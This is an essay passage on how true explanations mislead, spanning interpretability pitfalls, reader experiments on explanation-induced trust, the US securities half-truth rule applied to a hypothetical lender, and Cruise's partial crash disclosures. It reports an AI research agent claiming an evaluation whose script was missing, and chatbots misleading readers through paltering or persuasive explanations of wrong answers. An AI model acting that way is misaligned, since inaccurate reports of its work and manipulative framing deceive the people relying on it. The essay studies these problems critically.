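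*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) documented the problem in an early language model. One neuron appeared to respond to song titles, but the sentences that activated it most strongly in a set from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that annotators in the control experiment found a pattern in 80% of the sets of strongest examples for real units of the network, and in 82% of the sets for random directions in its internal space. They found one in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. The network places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction will resemble one another, and a convincing label for them is not evidence that the network uses the feature.

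Three checks address this:

- Sample at random from the feature's full range, including weak activations, and use more than one dataset.
- Give someone only the label and have them predict which new passages will activate the feature. "Missed payments" would fail this badly in Bob's case.
- Repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even then. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

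A faithful label can still mislead when read alone. In a user study of *DECODE* (2026), a tool for comparing internal features, one feature responded to the word "state" and another to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state". Both labels were faithful, but only reading them side by side showed that the boundary between the features was arbitrary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also points out that the examples that activate a feature most strongly show only what correlates with its activity, not what causes it.

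### Circuits and the choice of score

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers propose as the mechanism behind some behavior. To test it, they replace all activity outside the circuit with uninformative values and check whether the behavior remains. This replacement, called ablation, can be done in several reasonable ways.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The task is to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. A score of 1 means the circuit prefers the correct name as strongly, on average, as the full model does.

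| Replacement for the rest of the network | Score | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity over other sentences | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Activity from one other sentence | 0.644 | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Constants tuned to match the full model | 0.906 | 100% | 10.0% |

A researcher could truthfully report a faithfulness score of 0.956 or 0.644 for the same circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) had already found that these scores change with the type of ablation, the size of the dataset used to compute the averages, and whether researchers remove whole components or only the connections between them.

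The last column is more troubling, because the setting with the lowest score reproduces the most errors. In a separate set of 26,000 sentences, the model made only 225 mistakes. At the rates in the first row, the circuit would make the same choice as the model almost 99% of the time but fail to reproduce most of its mistakes, so it would be little help to someone investigating why the model fails. The lender's 98% fidelity was high for the same reason, since the cases that mattered were too few to lower the average much.

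Zhang and colleagues attributed part of the problem to models' tendency to err on close calls, which any approximation will disturb. When they compared errors with equally close correct answers, several gaps in larger models shrank, but the gaps on the two-names task remained. They then searched for missing parts and found an extended circuit that reproduced 75.1% of the errors in the separate set, up from 14.2%, while losing only 0.41 percentage points of agreement on correct answers. It also beat random extensions of the same size. A fair report of a circuit would give its score under every common type of ablation and show agreement on right and wrong answers separately.

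### Case studies picked from many attempts

Published accounts of a network's internals often focus on a few vivid examples. Suppose one feature in 20 looks meaningful by chance. A team that inspects 200 can expect to find ten such features, and if it publishes the best three, readers will take them as typical. This is cherry-picking if the team had promised a representative sample, but if it never said how it would choose examples, readers have no rule to check its selection against.

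The remedy is to publish how many cases the researchers examined, how they chose the ones they describe, and what happened in the rest. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) does this for 100 cases in which a standard score ranked two circuits in the wrong order. It states the conditions for inclusion, reports every outcome, and tests each repair on prompts not used to find it. It also states that its repair rate describes only these 100 persistent failures, which stops readers from applying the rate to circuits in general. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports where its circuits did no better than matched baselines and names two quantities its developers did not measure.

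Readers of such reports still have to trust the researchers unless someone reruns the work. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes a system that reruns interpretability studies, and tests it on studies by people and by AI research agents. Conclusions lacked sufficient justification in 23.3% of the system's checks. One agent reported evaluating a circuit with a particular metric, but the script for that evaluation was missing.

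## How readers draw false conclusions from true explanations

An explanation that leaves something out misleads readers only if they fill the gap with something false. An auditor can find the gap by examining the text or the model, but can't learn from either what readers will assume. To find that out, researchers have to show people explanations and ask what they believe.

### Supplying the wrong reason

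In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked 350 people to judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants saw a model's prediction for each applicant, and some also saw a chart of how much each feature counted for or against the applicant. The researchers had trained the models to be biased against women. Some models used gender directly, while others used the applicant's university and gave lower scores to applicants from women's colleges.

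The charts helped people notice the bias when gender appeared on them, but not when the university acted as a proxy for gender. One participant saw a negative bar for a women's college and wrote that the applicant "didn't go to a good college". The chart was accurate, since the college had lowered the score, but the participant wrongly assumed the reason was the college's quality.

The researchers then told everyone that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, and told some groups which universities were associated with women. People who had seen only the university and now learned both facts rated the model as less fair than they had before, which suggests they had missed the link to gender. But the researchers had raised the subject of discrimination before the second rating, and that may explain part of the change.

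### Adding detail that has no bearing on the question

Correll, Havens and Nourani ran the bar-exam experiment in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate because most candidates pass. The explanations included that figure but omitted that a model predicting that everyone would pass would be 94.8% accurate.

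Each participant judged whether eight candidates would pass. The first group (28 people) saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. The second (27) also saw accuracy statistics. The third (28) saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and the three similar candidates with their real results.

The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. They also followed 89.3% of its mistakes, compared with 75.3%. Average trust scores were 16.8 in the first group, 20.1 in the second and 25.3 in the third, but only the difference between the first and third was statistically significant. Satisfaction with the explanation was 34.2 in the third group and 26.4 in the others.

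In the first group, 12 of the 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender in their written comments. Fewer did so in the groups that saw more. Nobody in any group worked out that the model used only race and gender.

The effect on fairness ratings was much weaker. Ratings of gender fairness, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between groups. Only the racial fairness rating did. It was 3.9 out of 7 in the first group and 4.8 in both of the others, so the charts and similar candidates did not raise it further.

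With fewer than 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. It also used only one task and one extreme model. Because it added the material in a fixed order, it can't separate the effect of more detail from the effect of particular details. For instance, the accuracy figure may have misled people because it lacked a comparison rather than because it added detail.

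### Sounding like an expert

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, varied how explanations were framed. Each of 205 people rated their trust in 40 answers to exam-style questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right and came with valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong, and a language model had written persuasive explanations for them. The researchers' measure, the trust miscalibration gap, is

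$$\Delta T = \text{average trust in wrong answers} - \text{average trust in right answers}$$

The trust gap is average trust in wrong answers minus average trust in right ones, so it is clearly negative when readers can tell the two apart and near zero when they can't. Participants said they based about 65% of their ratings on the explanation. In those ratings, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a gap of −0.06. When participants relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. The gap across all ratings was about −0.37, so participants as a whole were somewhat harder to fool than the headline result suggests.

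People trusted wrong answers less than right ones in mathematics and logic (by 1.03 points), but more in biology and medicine (by 0.34 points) and in business (by 0.51 points). The two most effective framings combined citations or statistics with a neutral tone, while flattery and sympathy were generally less effective.

These explanations defended wrong answers, so the experiment is evidence about tone, not about true explanations. No one saw an answer without an explanation, so the experiment also does not show whether the explanations raised trust at all.

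*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that a chatbot instructed to use only accurate information while arguing for a conspiracy theory still raised people's belief in it by 4.55 points, about a third of the effect without that restriction. The paper compares the method to paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, because the chatbot could stress suggestive facts and leave out their context.

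### Giving arguments for and against

One possible remedy is to also show readers the case against an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

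| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped them tell the two apart about as well as the two-sided explanation did. Only the one-sided arguments raised acceptance of both. These figures don't support the paper's abstract, which states that reasoning traces made people accept answers whether or not they were correct, and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

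The group that saw the two-sided version accepted wrong answers least often, at a rate about seven percentage points below the group that saw no explanation. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the full reasoning. But a different model had written the one-sided arguments after the first model answered. A reader's sense of understanding is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is accurate.

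Two-sided letters might not have helped Alice. If Bob had written the arguments against his own decision, he could have mentioned her steady job and still left out gender.

### Disclosing a model's limits

A provider could instead warn readers about a model's weaknesses. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with 418 people in the UK, who rated a skin-cancer model's predictions on 15 images. One group saw no example predictions beforehand. Three other groups saw confident examples, unconfident examples, or one of each. A fifth saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

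A check confirmed that people had taken in the warning, but they trusted the predictions about six points more, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the group that saw no examples. Being open about a flaw may have made the system seem more trustworthy in general. The experiment can't establish that, because the warned group did not differ significantly from the group that saw the same kinds of example without the warning. The difference from the group that saw no examples also appeared only in ratings of individual cases. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, it was not significant once the researchers adjusted for people's initial trust.

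Warnings can have a more useful effect when they are directly relevant to the decision. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people made parole decisions with and without AI recommendations. Their decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias when the recommendations came with a display of the model's possible ethnic bias than when people decided alone, but balanced recommendations without the display did nearly as well. The displayed bias levels were randomly generated, so the study shows that a warning can change behaviour but doesn't show that people used accurate information about a model.

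### Testing an explanation on its readers

Most of these experiments measured trust, agreement or satisfaction, which are indirect signs of being misled, since someone can trust a model for good reasons or distrust it for bad ones. Judging the text alone is also unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), raters who labelled persuasive statements agreed less about which were misleading than about any other category. Their agreement was 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

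A more direct test asks readers about the omitted fact:

1. Recruit people similar to the explanation's recipients and divide them into groups at random.
2. Give one group the explanation as the provider wrote it. Give another group the same explanation with the omitted fact stated plainly.
3. Ask both groups the same question about that fact.
4. Work out the share of each group that holds the false belief, and subtract the second share from the first.

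If $F$ is the share holding the false belief, the misleadingness of the explanation is

$$M = F_{\text{as written}} - F_{\text{fact added}}$$

Subtracting the second group's share allows for people who misread, guess or refuse to believe what they are told. The result measures the explanation's net impression, which is what an ordinary reader believes after reading it, as distinct from the literal meaning of each sentence. Net impression is also a legal test in consumer law.

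Suppose an auditor tests Bob's letter to Alice on 600 people who have recently applied for loans. A third group learns only that Bob refused her. Everyone answers two questions: would he also have refused a man with the same income and experience, and would they contest the decision in her place? These results are invented:

| Group (200 people each) | Believe he would have refused the man | Would contest |
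|---|---|---|
| Refusal only | 80 (40%) | 50 (25%) |
| Bob's letter | 130 (65%) | 20 (10%) |
| Bob's letter with the fact about gender | 20 (10%) | 120 (60%) |

The letter's misleadingness is 65% − 10% = 55 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Judging by the third group, 40% would have held the false belief even if Bob had given no reasons, so silence accounts for 30 of the 55 points and what he wrote accounts for the other 25. This split distinguishes a half-truth from a pure omission, which $M$ alone can't do.

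The question about contesting tests whether the omission is material. If Bob had left out only how his model rounds incomes, $M$ could still be high, but learning about the rounding would hardly change what anyone did.

With only 28 people per group, as in the bar-exam experiment, the margin of error on the 25-point difference would be about 25 points, so the auditor could barely distinguish the effect of the letter from that of no letter.

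The question itself can also distort the result. Asking about a man with the same record suggests that gender matters, which could correct the reader's false belief before the auditor measures it and make the letter look less misleading than it is. The auditor can start with an open question, such as why Bob refused the loan, and then mix the gender question with others about age or address. As a similar precaution, Goyal and colleagues did not mention fairness until participants had judged their first ten applicants.

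The choice of readers also matters. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, people aged 18 to 24 trusted wrong answers 0.14 points less than right ones, while those aged 65 and over trusted them 1.07 points less. A provider that chose its own panel could pick readers who are hard to mislead. It could also word the added statement so obscurely that the second group misses the point, which would lower $M$. Someone outside the provider's control should therefore choose the panel and write the added statement and the questions.

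Language models would be cheaper than people for testing how readers interpret explanations, but they are a doubtful substitute. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used models as stand-ins for non-expert readers and found that written explanations of energy forecasts raised the models' confidence without improving their accuracy. A control with uninformative text suggested that the presence of text, not its content, caused the rise. People may react differently. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared models with 391 people who had read short persuasive messages and found that the models struggled to simulate how people's beliefs changed.

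The test can't reveal what a provider left out, because the auditor has to know that gender affected the decision before writing the question. A high score alone doesn't show that Bob meant to mislead Alice.

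## The rule against half-truths in US securities law

An auditor who shows that a true letter misled its readers must still identify a rule that the provider broke. US securities law has a rule against half-truths for companies that raise money from the public, and it applies directly when a company describes its AI system to investors. A refused loan applicant cannot sue under it, but courts applying it have had to decide how much a speaker may leave out, and any rule for explanations of model behavior would have to settle the same question.

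### What an investor must prove

Rule 10b-5 is a regulation of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets. Part (b) forbids untrue statements of material facts. It also forbids leaving out a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made", given the circumstances, "not misleading". This second prohibition is the rule against half-truths. The rule does not expressly give investors a right to sue, but courts have long held that it implies one.

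Judge Aframe (2026), in *Premca Extra Income Fund LP v. Angle*, listed the elements of a claim for the federal appeals court in Boston. For a half-truth, they amount to this:

- **A statement.** The investor has to identify particular words. Courts go through a complaint one statement at a time and do not judge the general impression left by a year of announcements.
- **An omitted fact that makes the statement misleading.** The investor has to explain why the words mislead without it.
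- **Materiality.** In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court asked whether a reasonable investor would probably think that the omitted fact significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) adopted this test for Rule 10b-5.
- **Scienter.** This is the guilty state of mind that securities fraud requires, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness.
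- **A connection with buying or selling a security.**
- **Reliance.** The investor must have acted on the statement. *Basic* made this much easier to prove. In an efficient market, the share price reflects what a company has told the public, so a court can presume that anyone who traded at that price relied on the company's statements, even without reading them.
- **A loss that the deception caused.** Investors usually point to a fall in the share price when the truth came out.

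In the cases below from 2015 or later, the judges were deciding only whether a lawsuit could go ahead. They therefore assumed that the investors' properly pleaded allegations were true, although nobody had proved them.

### Silence is not a half-truth

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court distinguished half-truths from silence. Macquarie owned a subsidiary that stored bulk liquids. According to the investors, its largest product was No. 6 fuel oil, which is typically about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would cap the sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%.

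An SEC rule called Item 303 requires the management's discussion in a company's regular reports to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to materially affect the company's revenue or income. An investor, Moab Partners, argued that Macquarie had broken Item 303 by not mentioning the cap, and an appeals court held that this breach alone could support a fraud claim.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5(b) refers to "statements made", so an investor must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The rule doesn't cover pure omissions, even when another law required the company to disclose the information. The justices added that Congress knew how to create liability for silence, because section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 expressly covers the omission of facts that a company was required to state.

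The Supreme Court gave the example of a half-truth in which a seller tells a buyer that there may be two new roads near a property, but not that a third might cut through it. It also compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert.

In a footnote to the decision, the Supreme Court declined to decide when a statement misleads as a half-truth or whether other parts of Rule 10b-5 cover pure omissions. The SEC can still take action against a company that violates Item 303.

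### Opinions that hide what the speaker knows

A company can try to avoid making a factual claim by stating a belief. Omnicare, a pharmacy services company, wrote that it believed its contracts with drug suppliers and healthcare providers complied with the law. This appeared in its registration statement, the document a company files with the SEC before offering shares to the public. The government later sued Omnicare. Investors complained that the company had not disclosed concerns among its lawyers, though they did not accuse it of doubting its own statement.

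The Supreme Court ruled on the case in 2015. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Court held that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can be liable if it did not sincerely hold the opinion, or if it left out material facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion. The Court sent the case back for a lower court to apply this test.

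Aframe recounts the justices' example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful. The company must disclose if its lawyer took the opposite view. It need not disclose that one junior lawyer disagreed with several senior ones, because a reasonable investor doesn't expect every known fact to support an opinion.

Courts now apply this under Rule 10b-5, as in *Premca*, although *Omnicare* was a section 11 case. In August 2023, the robot vacuum maker iRobot told its shareholders that it expected regulators to approve its sale to Amazon. The European Commission had just moved its review to a second phase, a step it took with only 2.1% of the mergers it received in 2022. According to the complaint, iRobot's executives also knew that Amazon had refused to give the Commission information about its search engine. The court let investors sue over the prediction, even though iRobot had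 warned alongside it that approval was not certain.

The court rejected claims about three earlier statements that Amazon was working "cooperatively" with regulators. The executives knew by then that Amazon had held back some information, but they could have thought that hard bargaining was compatible with cooperation. The prediction was riskier to publish because the omitted facts bore directly on whether it would come true.

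### How close the omitted fact must be

A seller who tells a buyer about two roads but omits a third has made a misleading statement. In *Half-truths* (1999), Langevoort examined an older version of this example and found it too easy. A harder case is a seller who knows of no third road but does know that a neighbor is planning something just as harmful to the property. The omitted fact is of a different kind from the disclosed ones, but it matters just as much to the buyer.

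Lawyers argued over this in *Macquarie*. According to *Half-Truths* (Zelichov, 2026), the company's lawyer wanted the rule to cover only omitted facts that were "like in kind in both subject matter and specificity". The investor's lawyer argued that the omitted fact only had to be on the same subject, broadly defined. The Justice Department's position was about as broad as the investor's. It argued that a management's discussion that leaves out a required trend is itself a misleading half-truth. The justices did not choose between these positions.

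In January 2026 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, came close to the company's position in *Newtyn Partners, LP v. Alliance Data Sys. Corp*, an opinion by Judge Readler (2026). The case concerned Loyalty Ventures, which ran a Canadian rewards program called AIR MILES. In early 2021 the program's second-largest client, the grocery chain Sobeys, told Loyalty's parent company that it intended to leave by the end of 2022. The parent company then agreed to halve the annual fee, and Sobeys put off its earliest exit date by a year.

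Later in 2021, when Loyalty was about to become a separate company, it told investors that it had "deep, long-standing relationships" with large businesses and named Sobeys as one of them. It did not mention the threat to leave or the new terms. Sobeys gave notice in June 2022. When Loyalty announced this, its shares fell 45% in a day. Loyalty filed for bankruptcy in March 2023.

The investors lost. Readler wrote that a statement is not a half-truth if the words and the omitted facts operate on different "levels of generality", and that there must be a "reasonably close fit" between them. In an earlier case he cited, a tire maker had expressed confidence in the safety of its tires and so had to disclose evidence that they were unsafe. Praise for a relationship, by contrast, implies nothing about the terms of a contract.

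In reaching this result, the court also found the praise too vague to be material, pointed to Loyalty's warnings that clients might leave, and saw too little evidence of scienter. Another court could therefore reach the same result without adopting the test.

The test usefully limits the rule, since without some limit a company that named a client in passing might have to describe every problem it had with that client. But the test also makes vague wording safer than precise wording, as do two other parts of the decision. Three of the program's ten largest clients had announced that they were leaving, and investors complained that Loyalty never disclosed that these three were in the top ten. The court answered that Loyalty had never named its top ten clients, so the omission didn't make any of its statements misleading. Loyalty had also warned that losing any of these clients "could" reduce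 revenue, after some had already decided to leave, and the court held that a warning about the future doesn't imply anything about the present.

Courts disagree on that last point. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook described improper access to user data as something that might happen. Investors said this had already happened, through the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. As Langevoort recounts, a different appeals court voted two to one to let them sue. The Supreme Court heard arguments in November 2024 but dismissed the case without deciding it.

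### Whether the rule is too narrow

Langevoort thinks the Court misapplied its own example in *Macquarie*. Companies have to list their known trends in the management's discussion. If a company describes two and leaves out a third, investors will assume the list is complete, just as the buyer does with the roads. He accepts that a company would deceive nobody if it openly refused to fill in the section, because investors would know something was missing. But a company that fills it in and leaves out the worst item has, in his view, told a half-truth. The ruling did not forbid that argument, but he expects defendants to claim it did.

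He also doubts that the SEC can make up for the lost private lawsuits. Two of the three tiers of civil penalties require proof of fraud, so a company that stays silent risks much less. He writes that "Compliance becomes wordplay" as corporate lawyers learn which phrases courts tolerate and draft accordingly. As one remedy, he considers having the SEC require executives to certify that, to their knowledge, a report omits nothing material that it was required to include. An executive who certified a report despite knowing of such an omission would be making a false statement.

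In *Doing Things With Half-Truths* (2025), Azmat objects more broadly to the courts' approach. He calls it "Half-Truth Textualism" because it compares what a company literally stated with what it left out, and he thinks this misunderstands how language works. He proposes "Half-Truth Functionalism", which treats a disclosure as an act with a purpose and would have courts ask whether the company intentionally concealed material facts. He argues that this would catch more wordplay and screen out weak lawsuits. But intent is often the hardest element to prove, so a rule that relies on it more could help a provider whose misleading explanations come from software that nobody examined closely.

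There are good arguments for a narrow rule too. The law lets people keep some information to themselves, partly because they would otherwise have less reason to discover it. Langevoort observed in 1999 that a broad rule against half-truths could override that right almost any time someone speaks, since it is hard to negotiate without touching on a material subject. He also pointed out that companies often publish information for reasons unrelated to investors, such as attracting customers. Investors should infer less from such statements, and he thought courts were justified in dismissing more half-truth claims about them than about face-to-face dealings.

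*Basic* also lets everyone who traded at a distorted price join a single case, so one badly worded sentence can cost a company a great deal. Judges rather than Congress created the investor's right to sue. *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2023), the Supreme Court's notice of the question it would decide, described it as a right that the Court had construed narrowly. Zelichov, a lawyer at Katten, welcomes *Newtyn* because it should discourage investors from defining the subject of a statement so broadly that almost any omission relates to it.

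These arguments are much weaker for an explanation like Bob's, which he wrote to Alice because she had asked why he refused her application. A lender may have a fair claim to keep the details of its model private, but the law does not need to reward the discovery that the model penalizes women.

### What the speaker has to know

Rule 10b-5 is the hardest of the main federal provisions on half-truths to use, because it requires scienter. Two sections of the Securities Act of 1933 require less:

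| Provision | What it covers | Who can sue | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5(b) | False statements and half-truths connected with buying or selling securities | Investors and the government | Scienter |
| Section 17(a)(2) | Obtaining money or property through false statements or half-truths when offering or selling securities | In most courts, only the government | Negligence |
| Section 11 | False statements, half-truths and omissions of required facts in a registration statement | People who bought the securities | For the company, almost none; most other defendants can escape liability by proving reasonable care |

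Recklessness under Rule 10b-5 is more than carelessness, and Aframe describes it as "closer to being a lesser form of intent". A 1995 statute requires an investor's complaint to contain specific facts that make guilty intent at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. For "soft" information, such as opinions and predictions, the Sixth Circuit requires actual knowledge of the omitted facts.

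The Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that the SEC need not prove scienter under section 17(a)(2). In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), it described a company's liability under section 11 as "virtually absolute", even for innocent misstatements.

Suppose a lender about to sell shares states in its registration statement that outside testers found its model 95% accurate. The same testers found it far less accurate for women, but an engineer left that finding out of the summary, and the executives never saw it. If the omission is material, the lender is liable to buyers under section 11. Under section 17(a)(2), the SEC would have to show that the executives should have asked for the full results. Under Rule 10b-5, investors would probably lose unless they could show that the executives had ignored an obvious reason to ask.

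### Applying the rule to Bob's letter

If Rule 10b-5 covered loan refusals, the statement would be Bob's sentence about income and years of work. The omitted fact would be that Alice would also have got the loan if her application had listed her as male.

This would pass even the narrow test in *Newtyn*, because both facts are equally specific changes that would have reversed the decision. Bob could object that he never claimed to have listed every such change, but the seller could say the same about the roads.

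Other true explanations would be harder to challenge:

- If Bob had written only that Alice's "overall profile" fell short, a court following *Newtyn* would probably find the words too general to imply anything about gender. He would be safer for having told her less, so a rule for explanations would need to require a minimum of detail as well as forbid half-truths.
- The lender in the segregated town could report that ethnicity contributed nothing to an applicant's score. The omitted fact is that it refuses everyone in her ethnic group. The lender could argue that its statement was about how the formula works, while the omitted fact is about who gets loans. Whether that succeeded would depend on how broadly the court defined the subject.
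- The lender that advertised a surrogate with 98% fidelity left out that all the disagreements concerned women. This fits the statement closely, because it qualifies the figure itself.

If Bob had written that he believed his model treated men and women alike, *Omnicare* would apply. He could be wrong without being liable, unless he had left out a test of his own that showed the opposite.

The gender result would almost certainly be material. An investor's total mix of information includes filings, news reports and analysts' questions, but Alice had only the letter, so one omitted fact could change her whole understanding of the decision. A reader test could provide evidence of materiality by measuring how many more people would contest the decision once they learned of the gender result.

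Bob might answer that he had published his explanation specification online, including that his software never varies gender. The drug company Apellis won with a similar defense in August 2026. It had announced that it observed no cases of retinal vasculitis, an inflammation that can damage sight, in trials of an eye drug. Investors called this a half-truth because the trials were not designed to detect the condition. Judge Aframe (2026), in *In re Apellis Pharmaceuticals, Inc. Securities Litigation*, found nothing misleading. The company had published and followed its testing plan, which included the standard test for the condition at the start, middle and end of the trials.

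But a footnote leaves open a different result when the technical documents are so dense that the plain-English summary could mislead a reasonable investor. Most refused applicants would be in the same position as that investor if they were given a page of software settings. Bob would have a better defense if he had written in the letter itself that his explanations never consider changes to gender.

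Scienter would depend on how he produced the letter. If he saw the gender result and discarded it, he intended to mislead her. If he knew the model used gender and told the software not to vary it, a court might call that reckless, although he could reply that he only wanted to give applicants advice they could follow. If the software stopped at the first answer and he looked no further, he was probably negligent at most.

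Alice would also need evidence of what Bob knew. In *Premca*, two unnamed iRobot managers described meetings where the company's chief legal officer told the executives about Amazon's refusal. In *Newtyn*, the court gave little weight to the many allegations that the investors had copied from another lawsuit without checking them. Alice would have only the letter as evidence unless someone who worked with Bob came forward.

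She could show reliance, because she spent two years following his advice instead of contesting the refusal. Her loss is harder to define, because she was denied the loan by the refusal rather than the letter. The letter deprived her of the chance to challenge the refusal sooner. If she would not have challenged it anyway, the letter did her much less harm.

### Where the comparison fails

Alice did not buy or sell a security, so Rule 10b-5 gives her no claim. She would have to rely on other laws, such as those on credit and consumer protection. Unlike Alice, an investor who finds a company's report evasive can decline to invest, and analysts can question the company's managers on a conference call. The court in *Newtyn* expected investors to read cheerful statements alongside pages of warnings. It would be unreasonable to expect the same of someone reading a short letter about her own application.

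A letter also has no market price. The presumption in *Basic* works because a misleading statement can distort a price that thousands of people pay. If a lender sends misleading letters to 10,000 applicants, each applicant would have to show that she read her letter, believed it and acted on it. Many would have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, and no sudden fall in a share price would reveal the deception or help measure the damage. But a lender would not face the huge claims that make judges cautious in securities cases, so judges would have less reason to read the rule narrowly.

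Scienter fits even less well, because often no single person composes an explanation. One engineer might exclude gender from the explanations because applicants cannot act on it. Another might choose the ranking rule, a language model might write the letter, and a manager who has seen only the accuracy figures might approve it. The applicant would be misled even though nobody meant to mislead her. Companies had this problem before AI. Langevoort describes how a message can change as it passes up a company's hierarchy, because subordinates are tempted to adjust it to suit themselves. If liability depends on what the person at the top knew, a lender may benefit from keeping that person uninformed.

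A negligence standard like the one in section 17(a)(2) would suit such cases better. Alice would have to show that a careful lender would have checked what its letters left out, but not that any of the engineers had a guilty mind. When gender is one of the model's inputs, a lender can switch that entry on past applications, run the model again and count how many decisions change. Discrimination through a proxy takes more work to find, and a court would have to decide how much of that work to expect from a lender.

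## Court cases over partial accounts of AI systems

Cruise was a driverless-taxi company majority-owned by General Motors. Much of what it said about a 2023 crash was true but left out what happened next. There is a great deal of evidence of what Cruise knew, because a law firm reviewed its internal discussions, prosecutors charged it with a crime, and investors sued.

### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the robotaxi's software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet and severely injured her.

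An account that ends at the first stop puts the blame on the other driver. The second movement was the robotaxi's own mistake.

Judge Shalina Kumar's opinion in the Eastern District of Michigan, *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* (2025), is the main ruling in the investors' suit and describes what the press received. According to the investors, Cruise gave journalists a video that ended before the robotaxi moved again, and talking points saying that the car had come to a complete stop right after the impact. A communications manager said that the car had braked aggressively and that "at the request of the police the AV was kept in place". Most readers would take that to mean it had stayed where it first stopped.

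Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that Cruise hired to review its response, found that staff played or tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators. Connection problems kept some officials from seeing the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it aloud, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said that the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop and that it learned of the second movement from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video.

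Cruise also sent a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal safety regulator. According to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, the report described the crash but omitted the second movement and the dragging. Smith (2024), a legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that Cruise included both in its later 30-day report.

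On October 6, Forbes asked Cruise about a local politician's allegation that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise said it had shared all pertinent information with regulators and investigators and had nothing to add. Cruise publicly acknowledged the dragging on October 24, the day the DMV suspended its permits.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel's review, published in January 2024, concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had tried to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Smith points out that although the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors (GM), its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length and contains nothing about GM's.

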